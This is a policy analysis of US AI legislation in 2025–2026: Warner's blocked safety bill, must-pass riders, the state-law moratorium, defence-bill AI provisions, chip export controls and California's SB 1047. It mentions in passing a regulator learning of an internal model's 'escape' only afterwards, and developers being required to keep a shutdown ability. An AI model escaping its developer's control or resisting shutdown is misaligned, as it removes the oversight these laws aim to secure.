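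Negotiators were considering a duty of care for AI developers. The commerce secretary could ask a company to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, a Senate aide and a lobbyist told Reuters (*US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

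OpenAI was the most supportive of the companies, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). But the senators were already disagreeing over how far to go, as *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) had reported a day after the first hopeful story. On 15 September, Thune said only "we'll see" if the bill "gets any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect any AI measure to be ready for a vote.

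Early on 29 September, Semafor reported that the talks had stalled. Cruz said he wanted to move forward, but that without a bipartisan agreement "any markup would have to be during a lame duck" (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Warner made his request later that day.

### What Warner's bill would have required

Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes the bill's main provisions. An AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls for AI developers. Frontier developers would have to:

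- put safety plans in place;
- give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before its release;
- report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

Warner told the Senate that the bill was "as pared down as possible". It was narrower than his Secure AI Development Act, introduced on 21 July as S. 5061. That bill would have created a public registry of frontier models, a test facility at the National Security Agency (NSA) and databases of incidents, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. It would have required developers to give the NSA a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, at least 21 days before release. The fine for failing to comply would have been at least $100,000 for every day the model stayed on the market.

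The shorter bill covered fewer subjects, but Warner did not reduce its requirements for developers on those that remained, and he made two of them stricter. The minimum period of access rose from 21 days to 45. Incident reports became compulsory, whereas the July bill would have set up a voluntary reporting system, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026).

The two bills also differed in which agency would see a new model first. The NSA is an intelligence agency that works mostly in secret, while the Commerce Department deals with companies routinely and in public. In September, Trahan defended her choice of the Commerce Department by saying that her bill would keep AI safety "out in the open where the public can see it".

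A company can easily tell whether it has met a 45-day or a 72-hour deadline, but not whether it would meet standards that the board had yet to write. Senators would have been voting for rules nobody had seen, enforced by a body that did not yet exist. KOSA's duty of care met a similar objection, although a board that publishes detailed standards would give companies more guidance than that duty.

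The July bill would have covered any model that showed, or "could be modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health (Senator Warner's office (2026)). The Hawley and Blumenthal bill uses a threshold of computing power instead. With a threshold, developers know in advance whether the law applies, but the law can miss a dangerous model that took less computation to train. The July definition would cover that model, but a developer might have to test its system thoroughly to find out whether it had to register.

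The access rule also would not have covered powerful models that companies kept for their own use, because it applied 45 days before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI testing group Apollo Research, told the hearing on 30 September that evaluators should work inside companies while models are in development and internal use. Warner's incident reports and safety plans might have covered some of this period, but the board would have learned of an internal model's escape only after it happened.

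### The request and the objection

Warner planned to make his request on Thursday, 24 September, according to *Warner says AI safety can't wait* (Belmore, 2026). He made it the following Tuesday, in the Senate's last week before the election. The day before his request, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that the only AI measure with a plausible chance before November was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

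The bill still had no number, and Congress's public database lists bills by number, so outsiders could not easily find and study the text. The Senate can pass a bill that quickly, as it did in 2015 with a bill for a single veterans' hospital in Denver, but Warner's bill would have created a regulator for an industry.

Warner said every member of either party he had spoken to thought Congress needed to act, and that if it failed to "get safety right" it might also miss its chance to deal with jobs, liability and national security. Brian Schatz, the Hawaii Democrat who cosponsored the bill, asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, also spoke in favour.

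Cruz then objected. He said he shared the concerns about AI safety and was still working with Thune and Klobuchar on a bill about catastrophic risk. He gave three reasons for blocking Warner's bill. It would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he would prefer a role for "independent judges". It did not deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". And he said Congress "must not legislate on the issue of artificial intelligence hastily", or without involving both parties.

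### How good the objection was

The complaint about haste is fair for this text. No committee had held a hearing on it or amended it, and unanimous consent would have ruled out floor amendments. A drafting error in a bill of this kind could delay every major model release in the country, or exempt the model that most needed checking.

But Cruz was partly responsible for the lack of slower options. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill had been in his committee for exactly a year that day, and Legisletter lists no action on it after its referral. If Warner had introduced his bill normally, it would probably have gone to the same committee, since it creates a body in the Commerce Department. Unanimous consent would have let Warner bypass the committee, but it also let Cruz, as a single senator, stop the bill.

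Cruz's complaint about a closed process also applies to his own bill with Klobuchar and Thune. They had not published their draft, and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the negotiations. Cruz was also less worried about speed in February 2025, when the Senate passed his TAKE IT DOWN Act without a speech, four weeks after he reintroduced it. In his defence, the Commerce Committee had approved an earlier version of that act, and the act regulated a much narrower activity.

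His worry about the Commerce Department's power is harder to dismiss, and Warner's own letter from August supports it. If federal officials had treated new models from Anthropic and OpenAI haphazardly, a law giving them more power over releases could make the problem worse. Warner could answer that the problem came from having no rules, and that published standards would limit officials' discretion. Whether they would depends on how independent the board would be from the President, who chooses the commerce secretary.

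### What the request could achieve

The bill had almost no chance of becoming law that week. If Cruz had stayed silent, it would have gone to the House, where Johnson could have held it without a vote. Johnson spent that day at the White House with Trump and technology executives, and told reporters afterwards that lawmakers would "continue to assess and further deliberate". He did not commit to any legislation. The bill would also have needed the signature of Trump, who had called the risk it addressed a hoax.

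The live request put Cruz's name and reasons on record, whereas a hold might have stopped the bill without revealing either. Warner was also seeking re-election in November in a state with a large data-centre industry, and Axios reported in July that he had made AI a defining issue of the race. A public objection from a Texas Republican could help his campaign whatever happened to the bill.

Cruz's side had publicised Cory Booker's objection to the TAKE IT DOWN Act in the same way, and Booker later cosponsored that bill. Warner had less leverage because few people outside the industry could say a frontier model had personally harmed them, as Elliston Berry could say of a deepfake. Cruz could also say he was writing his own safety bill.

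The following evening Cruz also blocked the NO FAKES Act, Raw Story reported. Warner said on 1 October that he would keep pushing his bill, but he expected Congress to be away until after 3 November. By then the Senate had passed two of his other bills, one on cybersecurity in health care and one on customer service at the tax agency (Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

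| Measure | AI Risk Management and Security Act (Warner) | AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) |
|---|---|---|
| Days from introduction | None; the bill had no number when Warner made his request | 432 in committee by 5 December 2026 |
| Earlier versions | A broader bill, S. 5061, introduced 70 days before the request | None found |
| Hearings | None on the text | None on the text; Blumenthal promoted it at a hearing of another committee in September 2026 |
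| Markups | None | None |
| Floor debate | A short exchange among four senators | None |
| Recorded floor votes | None | None |
| Who stopped it | One senator, who chaired the relevant committee | Nobody on record; the committee has not acted |

Warner's bill got more discussion on the Senate floor than the TAKE IT DOWN Act did before the Senate passed it. The discussion could not improve the text, because Warner was asking the Senate to pass the bill as it stood and Cruz objected.

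### The White House accord

Later on 29 September the White House released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", signed by Trump and the technology executives. That day's lunch guests had included Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jeff Bezos of Amazon. The document makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and sets out layers of controls and audits that they should adopt.

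Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but a company that broke it would face no fine and no regulator. Asked why the public should trust the executives to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." Schatz's question about share prices, asked on the Senate floor that same day, is the obvious reply. A company that spends an extra month on safety tests while its competitors do not could lose customers, and a voluntary promise would not prevent that.

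The accord is still somewhat useful to supporters of a law because it records what the companies say they can do, which makes it harder for them to argue later that the same steps are impractical. It also includes the line that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Two weeks earlier, Thom Tillis, the North Carolina Republican, had similarly suggested that the industry should work out its own rules and Congress could then codify some of them. For the moment, though, the accord gave Johnson something to cite when reporters asked about legislation.

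Hawley was not satisfied. In The Washington Post on the day of the accord, he called for mandatory testing of models before release, citing national security. He also announced a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. At the hearing he chaired the next day, he said that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, are products like any other and that their makers should pay for the damage the agents cause. Most of the other Republicans on the panel talked about competition with China.

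### Why the bipartisan talks stalled

The talks between Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune do not seem to have failed because of industry opposition. OpenAI supported them, and a spokesperson said on 30 September that the company had held dozens of meetings in Congress in recent weeks and wanted legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". The public disagreements were mainly among lawmakers, over state laws and over who could stop a model, though companies can favour a law in general and still fight its details in private.

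Cruz would accept a federal standard only if it preempted state laws, and he had also pursued preemption in 2025. He argues that a company training one model for the whole country should not have to satisfy 50 sets of rules. Cantwell opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak, and she wanted independent testing. As a compromise, the Obernolte and Trahan bill would override state laws on AI development for only three years, but that clause made it unpopular with some safety advocates and some Democrats.

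The trade is a poor one for Democrats while Trump is President. They would give up laws that state officials enforce in return for federal duties enforced by an administration whose leader thinks AI needs no guardrail except himself. Even a strong bill would not fully solve this, because the commerce secretary could choose never to ask a company for proof that it was being careful. For Republicans, accepting federal duties without preemption would mean that companies had to follow both state and federal rules, and that a later administration could enforce the federal ones aggressively.

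The senators also had to decide who could block a model. Under the reported draft, the federal government would have that power. Cruz's remark about judges suggests a different design, in which officials would need to persuade a court. If an agency can block a model by order, the model stays off the market while the company appeals, whereas if the agency must go to court first, the model may remain available until a judge rules, unless the judge issues an emergency order. An agency can hire specialists and act within hours, but it answers to the President. A judge is independent of the President but would have to rely on expert witnesses, and might hesitate to stop a product worth billions over a risk that has not yet caused harm.

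The other bills had different answers to the same question, including Homeland Security in the House kill switch bill and the companies themselves in Kennedy's bill.

### Where the bills stood in early December 2026

Schatz had said the Senate should take up AI in the lame-duck session, or return before the election if a catastrophe occurred. By early December there was no sign that Cruz and Klobuchar had introduced their bill or scheduled a markup. Newsweek reported that AI bills were still in committee while members looked ahead to the Congress that convenes in January.

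Democrats won both chambers in the election, so they will write the next version of the bill. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote on 19 November that his party could hold as many as 56 Senate seats and that the Senate was "acting too slowly" (Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026)). Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for majority leader, has promised mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies (Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Industry leaders began preparing for a Democratic win before the vote, according to Gold (2026), in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*.

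Cruz will lose the Commerce Committee's chair in January, and with it his control over which AI bills the committee marks up. Like every other senator, he will still be able to object to unanimous consent requests. Even with 56 seats, Democrats would need at least four Republican votes to end debate on a contested bill, and then Trump's signature.

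## Attaching AI provisions to bills that must pass: the state-law moratorium and the annual defence bill

A sponsor who can't get unanimous consent can try attaching the text to a bill that Congress will pass anyway. Cruz stopped Warner's safety bill with a single objection, but no senator can block one clause in a 3,000-page defence bill that way. Several AI provisions became law as riders in December 2025. The most ambitious attempt, a ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, failed twice that year.

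### How a provision gets into a larger bill

AI provisions are usually attached to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets military policy and authorises military programmes. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Some bonuses and construction projects need the yearly renewal it provides, and no leader wants to end the streak, although the armed forces would keep operating without it because most of their money comes through separate spending bills. Chuzi (2020), in *Defense Lawmaking*, contrasts this record with the collapse of regular authorisation bills in other fields and proposes that other committees copy the defence committees.

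Work on the bill takes most of a year, and a rider can enter at any stage. In early summer the House and Senate armed services committees each mark up a version. The House committee debated its fiscal 2027 bill for 14 hours, according to the Washington Examiner's *House Armed Services Committee advances $1.15 trillion NDAA after 14 hour debate* (2026). On the House floor, members can add riders through the amendments that the Rules Committee allows. In the Senate, the bill's managers collect amendments that neither party opposes and pass them together by unanimous consent, so one senator's objection can keep an amendment out. Once a provision is in the text, opponents need to win a vote to remove it.

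In the autumn the chairs and senior minority members of the two committees negotiate a single text with the party leaders. They often skip the formal conference committee, which lets them add provisions that neither chamber has voted on. If a provision falls within another committee's subject, they normally ask that committee's leaders to approve it. Any of these people can keep a rider out without giving a public reason.

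Members then get one vote on the whole text, so a member who dislikes a single clause has to weigh it against the rest of the bill, such as a military pay rise. The President faces the same choice, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1998 that he cannot cancel individual parts of a law he signs. Leaders put the final fiscal 2026 text, more than 3,000 pages long, into an unrelated Senate bill and published it on 7 December 2025. The House passed it 312 to 112 three days later, the Senate passed it 77 to 20 on 17 December, and President Trump signed it the next day.

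Spending bills are the other common vehicle. The Congressional Research Service's *Examples of Legislative Provisions in Annual Appropriations Acts* explains that House Rule XXI prohibits general spending bills from including provisions that change existing law. But the House can waive its rules, and it doesn't count the stopgap bills that keep the government open as general spending bills. House Republicans could therefore put the TAKE IT DOWN Act into a stopgap bill in December 2024, though the stopgap bill then collapsed.

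Must-pass bills are also important for legislation unrelated to AI. *How a Good Government Bill Becomes a Law*, from the congressional newsletter First Branch Forecast, examined which bills on open and accountable government had been enacted. Many had passed as part of defence or spending bills. Almost all the others passed by suspension of the rules in the House and unanimous consent in the Senate.

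### Counting the laws inside other laws

Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020), in *More Effective Than We Thought*, call bills that became law inside other bills "hitchhikers". They identified these bills by using software to compare the text of bills that did not pass on their own with the text of laws from the same Congress, looking for whole bills that reappear inside a law.

LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* reports that, over two decades, about half of the bills that became law did so as "hitchhikers" inside other bills. Their sponsors were much more likely to belong to the minority party or to hold no leadership post than the sponsors of bills that passed alone. Counting hitchhikers doubled the number of members who could claim at least one success.

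The method counts only complete bills from the same Congress, so it misses ideas that Congress enacted in part or took from an earlier bill. It also can't show who persuaded the negotiators to include the text.

More recent figures from the Center for Effective Lawmaking, run by scholars at the University of Virginia and Vanderbilt University, cover House-passed bills that reached the Senate and Senate bills that had advanced beyond committee (Volden and Wiseman, *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate*, 2024).

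| | 115th (2017–18) | 116th (2019–20) | 117th (2021–22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| House-passed bills that became separate laws | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| House-passed bills embedded in other laws | 7% | 8% | 12% |
| Senate bills past committee that became separate laws | 24% | 21% | 29% |
| Senate bills past committee embedded in other laws | 7% | 10% | 18% |
| Senate bills past committee that died in the Senate | 49% | 44% | 37% |

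In the 117th Congress, 40% of House-passed bills became law in some form, and three in ten of those did so inside another law. Casas and colleagues found a much higher share, one half, mainly because they counted any bill whose text ended up in a law, while Volden and Wiseman counted only bills that had already made progress on their own. The gap suggests that many bills enacted inside other laws had never passed a chamber. *Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes*, a broader study by Volden, Wiseman and colleagues at the same centre, found that more bills now become law inside other measures than on their own.

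Some riders have a long history in Congress before negotiators add them to a bill, while others are new. Jeremy Gelman, a political scientist at the University of Nevada, Reno, traced the policy ideas in seven landmark laws back to their first appearance in Congress. About 15% of the ideas were added at the end of the process, when members had the least time to study them.

Casas and colleagues describe a broad safety law for a whole industry that passed after the chairman of the relevant committee took up the idea. In the 1960s, Senator Abraham Ribicoff introduced a bill that would have greatly strengthened federal regulation of car safety. It had 12 cosponsors but made no progress in the Commerce Committee. Early the next year, the committee's chairman, Warren Magnuson, introduced his own bill with much of Ribicoff's language and steered it into law in 1966.

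### The moratorium and the limits of reconciliation

The attempt to stop states from regulating AI began in a budget bill. Congress can pass such a bill through reconciliation, which limits Senate debate to 20 hours, so opponents cannot filibuster and a simple majority is enough. In 2025, Republicans held 53 Senate seats and used reconciliation to pass their main tax and spending bill without any Democratic votes.

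That faster process also limits what a bill can contain. Under the Byrd rule, any senator can challenge a provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its policy aim. The Senate's parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on whether the challenge is valid. If it is, the Senate removes the provision and continues with the rest of the bill, unless 60 senators vote to keep the provision.

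On 11 May 2025 Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee published a clause for the budget reconciliation bill that would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. It made exceptions for laws that would make AI easier to deploy and for general laws that treat AI like any other technology. The committee began its markup two days later, and on 22 May the House passed the whole bill 215 to 214.

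Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said in June that she had not known about the clause when she voted for the bill and would have voted against it if she had. Her vote alone would have changed the result. Her case is a clear example of how a rider can go unnoticed, since members had eleven days to read a bill of more than a thousand pages.

In the Senate the clause conflicted with the Byrd rule, because a ban on enforcing state laws neither spends nor raises federal money. Cruz, whose committee handled the clause, therefore made the ban a condition of broadband grants, so a state that regulated AI would lose federal money. The parliamentarian let the condition stay. In the version that reached the floor, the condition applied to $500 million in new grants, though Democrats argued that its wording could also put the existing $42 billion broadband programme at risk.

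The rewrite got around the rule but created a new problem for Cruz. If the condition covered the whole $42 billion, few states could afford to refuse the money, and senators from rural states would be voting to put their constituents' broadband at risk. If it covered only $500 million, the average state would give up about $10 million by refusing, which a large state could easily do without, so the moratorium would have bound the states least likely to pass ambitious AI laws.

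The moratorium also divided Republicans. Seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to remove it, as had 40 state attorneys general from both parties. Josh Hawley had promised to help take it out. Marsha Blackburn was worried about Tennessee's law protecting singers' voices from AI copies, and on 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the ban to five years and exempted state laws on children's safety and on people's voices and likenesses, as long as those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Critics pointed out that a company could claim that almost any law did this. Blackburn withdrew her support the next day, saying the text could let technology companies go on exploiting children and performers.

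At about four in the morning on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Blackburn and Maria Cantwell that removed the clause. Only Thom Tillis voted to keep it. Later that day the Senate passed the bill 51 to 50, with the Vice President breaking the tie.

The vote of 99 to 1 makes the moratorium look much less popular than it was. Cruz himself voted to remove it, because by then he had lost and had no reason to make his colleagues defend it. If all 47 Democrats and independents voted to remove the clause, the amendment needed four Republicans to reach 51 votes, since with three it would fail on a tie. Blackburn's change of mind probably decided the outcome. Preemption still had the support of the President, the House leadership and most of the Republican senators who had been ready to accept the deal two days earlier.

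### A second attempt, then an executive order

By November 2025 Republican leaders were again looking for a bill to which they could attach the moratorium on state AI laws, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to use the defence bill, and President Trump publicly called for a single federal standard.

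The defence bill solved one of Cruz's problems, since its provisions can cover almost any subject and need no connection to the budget. But opponents can filibuster the bill, so it needs 60 votes in the Senate and therefore support from Democrats. Nearly all Democrats opposed the moratorium, as did some Republican governors and senators. Early in December Scalise said that leaders would look for another way to pass it, and the bill's text, published on 7 December, did not include it.

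Four days later Trump signed an executive order directing the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered burdensome. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws, much as Cruz had tried to do by statute. California had the most to lose, since it has enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

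An order of this kind cannot repeal a state law. The President can direct federal lawyers and set conditions on federal money where Congress has given him that power, but only Congress, an agency acting under a law from Congress, or a court can override a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC has made this argument against every federal attempt to preempt state AI law since that December.

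| Measure | Moratorium in the budget bill | Preemption in the defence bill |
|---|---|---|
| Time in play | 51 days, from 11 May to 1 July 2025 | A few weeks in November and December 2025 |
| Hearings | None between the text's publication and the markup | None on a text |
| Markups | House Energy and Commerce Committee, two days after publication | None |
| Floor debate | As part of the debate on the whole budget bill | None |
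| Recorded votes | Senate, 99 to 1 to remove it | None |
| Who stopped it | A handful of Republican senators, with every Democrat | Party leaders, who lacked the votes |

Later proposals have been more modest. The Obernolte–Trahan bill would pause state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*), less than a third as long as the moratorium the House passed in 2025. Even so, preemption helped stall the Senate's safety talks in September 2026.

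### What the fiscal 2026 defence act included

While leaders were arguing about preemption, the negotiators accepted a number of other AI provisions with little public dispute. The main ones in the final act, and the two that attracted the most attention before leaders left them out, were:

| Provision | What it does or would have done | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek ban | Removes AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek from Defense Department systems | Enacted |
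| Security framework | Sets security requirements for AI that the department buys, which contractors would have to meet | Enacted |
| Model assessment team | Creates a team to write common standards for testing the department's AI models | Enacted |
| AI Futures Steering Committee | Studies more advanced AI, including systems that could match humans across most tasks, and reports to Congress | Enacted |
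| Autonomous weapons notices | Requires the department to tell Congress when it waives its own policy on autonomous weapons | Enacted |
| Outbound investment rules | Restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and some other technologies | Enacted |
| GAIN AI Act | Would have made chipmakers offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China | Dropped |
| State-law preemption | Would have overridden state AI laws | Dropped |

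The steering committee is the provision closest to the concerns behind the broad safety bills. It must forecast how the most capable models will develop, consider how the military should oversee them, and report by the end of January 2027. Few people outside the field noticed the provision. It places no duty on developers, though, and covers only the Defense Department's own use of AI.

The GAIN AI Act was in the Senate's version of the defence bill. Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, lobbied against it with the White House's support, and negotiators took it out. No member had to vote on the removal. A year later its sponsor, the Indiana Republican Jim Banks, told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at a Senate hearing that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the measure.

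The outbound investment rules show that provisions can survive even when they restrict private business. They passed on the third attempt. In July 2023 the Senate voted 91 to 6 to add an earlier and weaker version to its defence bill, but the chairman of the House Financial Services Committee opposed it and the negotiators dropped it. In December 2024 leaders tried again with the spending bill that also carried the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but that bill collapsed. By the third attempt, the Treasury already had a similar programme under an executive order, so investors had less to oppose.

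### The chip controls return in fiscal 2027

The fiscal 2027 bill has met much more opposition than its predecessor, for reasons unrelated to AI. The House passed its version on 22 July 2026 by only 216 to 212, with Democrats overwhelmingly opposed because of the war in Iran. Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version a week earlier for the same reason. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) also reports that House Republicans had arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, a contested bill on voter identification, before sending the defence bill to the Senate. Senate Republican leaders had already said they lacked the votes for that act. Legislators attach riders to must-pass bills because those bills are sure to pass, but a rider this divisive makes passage less certain.

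| | House version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Passed 216 to 212 on 22 July 2026 | Blocked by Democrats in July; still the committee's text in mid-October |
| General approach | Friendlier to industry; speeds up purchases of commercial products | More reports to Congress and limits on officials' travel until they meet set goals |
| AI chip exports | No equivalent of the Senate's package | Three export-control bills proposed as additions |

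The general comparison comes from *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026), which describes innovation as a bright spot in an otherwise bad-tempered year between Congress and the Pentagon. The mid-October status comes from *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), which compares the full House's bill with the Senate committee's.

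Banks had a new measure ready in July, the AI OVERWATCH Act, and secured a place for it in the Senate's text, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). It was one of three measures on China that supporters wanted in the bill. China's government denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains, Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, explains what each would do in its current form:

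- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell processors to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also deal with Chinese companies that use such chips remotely in foreign data centres, and give Congress 30 days to block export licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.
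- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, including those of the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Allied governments would get 150 days to bring their own export rules into line.

Any of these could still have been dropped, because the Senate Banking Committee handles export controls and its chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, had not endorsed them. He first endorsed them on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed.

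Several things had changed since Nvidia's success in 2025. In November, news emerged that Huang had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. Huang disputes that the person worked for China. Lawmakers and advocates said the news made chip legislation more likely, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026). Scott gave his approval shortly before opening a televised hearing where Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

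The measures had also become less costly for Nvidia. The company has told investors to expect no revenue from China and has stopped selling its older H200 chips there, though its licences allow it. It still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the latest quarter. Huang now says he supports legislation similar to what his company fought, which prompted Banks's complaint about the lobbyists. The sponsors also dropped an earlier draft's outright ban on servicing restricted machines in China. ASML, which expects about a fifth of this year's revenue to come from China, would instead need American permission to service them.

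As of 4 December, leaders had not published the final text, though Bloomberg expected it within days. The chip controls are only a proposal until both chambers pass the bill and Trump signs it. Leaders can still remove them, as they did with the GAIN AI Act, and the White House, which helped remove that act, will have seen this text too. The bill needs at least seven Democratic votes to reach 60 in the Senate. The controls may help win those votes, because Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, supports all three.

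### Why some provisions stay in

Most of the AI provisions that became law in the fiscal 2026 act instruct the Defense Department on what to buy, study, test and report. The armed services committees oversee the department and can usually settle such matters among themselves. The department may object to another report, but it depends on these committees for its authority and has little to gain from a public fight over a study.

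A provision that binds anyone else needs more people's consent. Export controls needed Scott's. A rule for AI developers in general would probably need the Commerce Committee's, and so Cruz's, until he gives up the chair in January. If Warner had tried to put his safety bill in the defence act, he would therefore have faced Cruz there too, but in private. The DEFIANCE Act would fare no better while the House leadership opposes a vote on it, because Speaker Johnson has a say over the final defence text as well as over the bills at the House desk. A rider can get a sponsor past a lone objector who has no formal role in the negotiations. The NO FAKES Act is a better candidate because it falls mainly to the Judiciary Committee, though Cruz could still press his party's leaders to keep it out.

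The opposition to a provision also has to be weak or divided by the time the negotiators meet. Studies and reports almost always meet this condition. The investment rules met it on their third attempt, and the chip controls may meet it on their second. Both concern competition with China, where members of both parties want to look tough and few voters would side with the companies. Companies also wanted preemption, but governors, attorneys general and parents' groups had their own reasons to fight it, and their senators knew that opposing it was more popular at home.

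Procurement rules lie in between, and their effects may extend beyond the military. A security requirement for AI that the Pentagon buys applies only to its suppliers, but these include some of the leading AI developers. A company that has secured a model for the Pentagon may find it easier to use the same methods for all its customers. It could instead keep a separate version for the military, as software companies often do, and then the public would gain little.

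### How much scrutiny riders get

Riders can receive less scrutiny than bills that pass by unanimous consent. A hotlined bill has its own title and number, so staff who read the hotline message know which text is at stake. A rider in a negotiated defence bill may be two pages out of 3,000, and by the time members see it, they can only vote on the whole bill. Volden and Wiseman similarly argue that large packages can break a deadlock but lack the transparency of a process with open amendments.

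Casas and colleagues suggest that the low profile of hitchhikers is an advantage, because members are more likely to judge such a provision on its merits than on which party gains from it. They found, for example, that the 2010 Affordable Care Act included nursing home rules from a Republican-sponsored bill, even though no Republican voted for the act. Kellogg (2026) is more suspicious, and argues in the Oxford thesis *Frankenstein's bills* that voters pay attention to a bill's title and main provisions, which lets legislators use the rest to serve interest groups.

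The AI cases give some support to both accounts. Nobody seems to have gained politically from the steering committee on advanced AI, and it might have become a partisan issue if it had been a separate bill. The moratorium fits Kellogg's account for its first eleven days, when it passed the House and at least one member who voted for it didn't know it was there. The account fails after that, because reporters, governors and state legislators spent June attacking the clause, and the Senate held a separate recorded vote on it, which it never did for the TAKE IT DOWN Act or the DEFIANCE Act.

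Blackburn and Cantwell were guaranteed that vote because senators can keep offering amendments to a reconciliation bill after debate time runs out. The final text of a defence bill usually cannot be amended, so opponents who miss a clause before the leaders publish the text, or who fail to persuade the negotiators, can only vote against the whole bill. Supporters of a clause that was left out usually cannot force a vote on it either. Banks had no way to demand a vote on restoring the GAIN AI Act in December 2025, and had to spend another year getting a stronger version to the same negotiators.

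## State frontier-AI laws in California and New York: broad safety bills that were narrowed and enacted

Broad safety bills have stalled in Congress, but two of the largest states enacted them in 2025. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September, and New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December. Both governors are Democrats, and their party controls both legislatures, so Republicans could not block the bills. The governors were the main obstacle. To get their signatures, lawmakers dropped most of the provisions that AI companies had opposed.

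### Who can stop a bill in Sacramento and Albany

In California and New York, a bill needs a majority of all members in each chamber, which in California means 21 of 40 senators and 41 of 80 Assembly members. Neither state has an equivalent of the U.S. Senate's 60-vote rule. Both require a recorded vote on passage, so a bill cannot pass by unanimous consent, the way the DEFIANCE Act did in the U.S. Senate.

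A California committee can recommend an uncontested bill for the consent calendar, a list of bills that a chamber passes without debate. A member who objects can have a bill taken off the list, but this only delays it slightly, because the bill then goes to an ordinary debate and a majority vote.

Both legislatures work to fixed calendars. In 2025 New York's lawmakers finished in June and California's in mid-September. California's Appropriations committees hold bills that cost the state money in a "suspense file" and decide on hundreds of them in one sitting, often without giving reasons. Bargaining runs up to the deadline, so late amendments are common, although the final text must be public for 72 hours before the last vote. A new California law normally takes effect the following January. An earlier start usually requires an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote (Moses 2026, *California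 State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

The governor acts on a bill last. Legislators can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but California's legislature has not done so in more than four decades.

### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations (1 followed by 26 zeros) and over $100 million to train, along with some modified versions of them. Developers would have had to:

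- write a safety plan before training a model, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage;
- keep the ability to shut the model down completely;
- hire an independent auditor every year;
- report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours;
- refrain from punishing whistleblowers, including contractors.

Under the bill, the Attorney General could have read the full audit reports and sued developers who broke the rules. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check their customers' identities. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier-AI rules by a Washington think tank, found that the bill went much further than the European Union's AI Act, whose negotiators never considered a mandatory shutdown power.

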